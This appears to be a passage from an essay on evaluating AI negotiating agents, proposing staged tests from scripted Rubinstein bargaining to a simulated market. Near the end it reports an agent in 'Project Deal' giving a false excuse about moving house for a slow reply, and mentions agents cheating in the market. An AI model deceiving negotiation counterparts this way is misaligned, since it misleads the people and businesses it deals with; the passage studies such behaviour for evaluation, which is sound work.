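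Making a test more realistic sometimes hardly changes the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, the new ranking of 11 models correlated at 0.90 with the old one. Both tests used the same scripted counterpart, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold against other agents or people.

Features can also interact, as Plott found with auction rules. Adding five features separately to a basic game takes six conditions, while testing every combination takes 32. An evaluator who can't run all 32 can at least test the pairs most likely to affect each other. The features should also come from the setting where the agent will work, since making the dictator game more like a charity collection did not help predict volunteering. Tilli's tests of separate properties could help evaluators choose which features to add.

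### An illustrative design for a negotiating agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to sell its used equipment. It could test the agent in four steps of increasing realism, while also running a simulated open market from the first day. This design illustrates how these methods could be combined, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The first step uses only scripted players. A seller will accept $40 or more for a laptop, a buyer will pay up to $70, and both know this. They take turns making offers, and each rejection shrinks the remaining gain by 10%. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes, Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this kind of bargaining has a unique equilibrium in which no player relies on an empty threat. If the player making an offer keeps a share x of the gain, the other must get as much as they could by refusing and making the next offer:

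1 − x = 0.9x

This gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53%. A seller who makes the first offer should keep $15.79 of the $30 gain, so two scripts that follow the equilibrium should agree immediately on $55.79. A script that never replies should produce missing data. If either result is wrong, the evaluator repairs the software before testing a model. A third script, which gives up 30% of its remaining room to bargain with each offer, provides a minimum standard for later tests. In *TERMS-Bench*, a script like this captured 39% of the available gains, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

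In the second step, the agent plays anonymous games, including the same bargaining problem with 30 points and no laptop. This shows whether it can do the calculations and refuse a loss. If it accepts a losing deal, the evaluator adds software that checks profits, then runs the remaining steps with and without the software. If the agent does worse than the simple script, the company may want a different model.

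The third step puts the payoffs back into stories, such as the sale of a laptop or a pallet of tiles, that give the agent no reason to be more generous in one than in another. This step shows whether the wording changes the deal. If the average price differs between stories, the next step should use several of them. Otherwise one story is enough, and the evaluator can run more trials of it.

The fourth step adds messages and repeated meetings, first separately and then together. The buyer's and seller's limits also become private, so $55.79 is no longer the correct price, and the evaluator has to compute a new equilibrium or use a script as the standard. This step shows whether talking helps the agent or costs it money. When Liang and Xu limited two negotiating copies of GPT-5-mini to numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. If the company's agent reveals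 its lowest price in messages, the evaluator should look for the same mistake in the market and try a version that sends only numbers. If the agent keeps giving returning buyers discounts without gaining anything, the evaluator should include returning buyers in the market too.

The market uses simulated goods and money. As in Project Deal, the evaluator runs several copies of it and assigns models to sellers at random. The counterparts should come from several companies, because Liang and Xu found that swapping which company's model sold and which bought could shift the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. The market can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in the games. In Project Deal, for example, one agent blamed a slow reply on being busy moving house. The evaluator could turn this into a small test where a false excuse gives the agent an advantage, then count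 how often the agent makes one.

The simulated market doesn't have to wait for any of the four steps, because a bad deal there costs nobody anything. In a market with real equipment, a bad deal could cost the company money, but a spending limit would protect it whether or not the games detect the agent's faults. The evaluator should record each agent's results in the games before looking at its behavior in the market. Over time, these records would fill the pass-and-fail table with real numbers. If most agents that cheated in the market had also failed the fourth step, and few honest ones had, the company would have grounds to keep agents that fail that step out of the real market.
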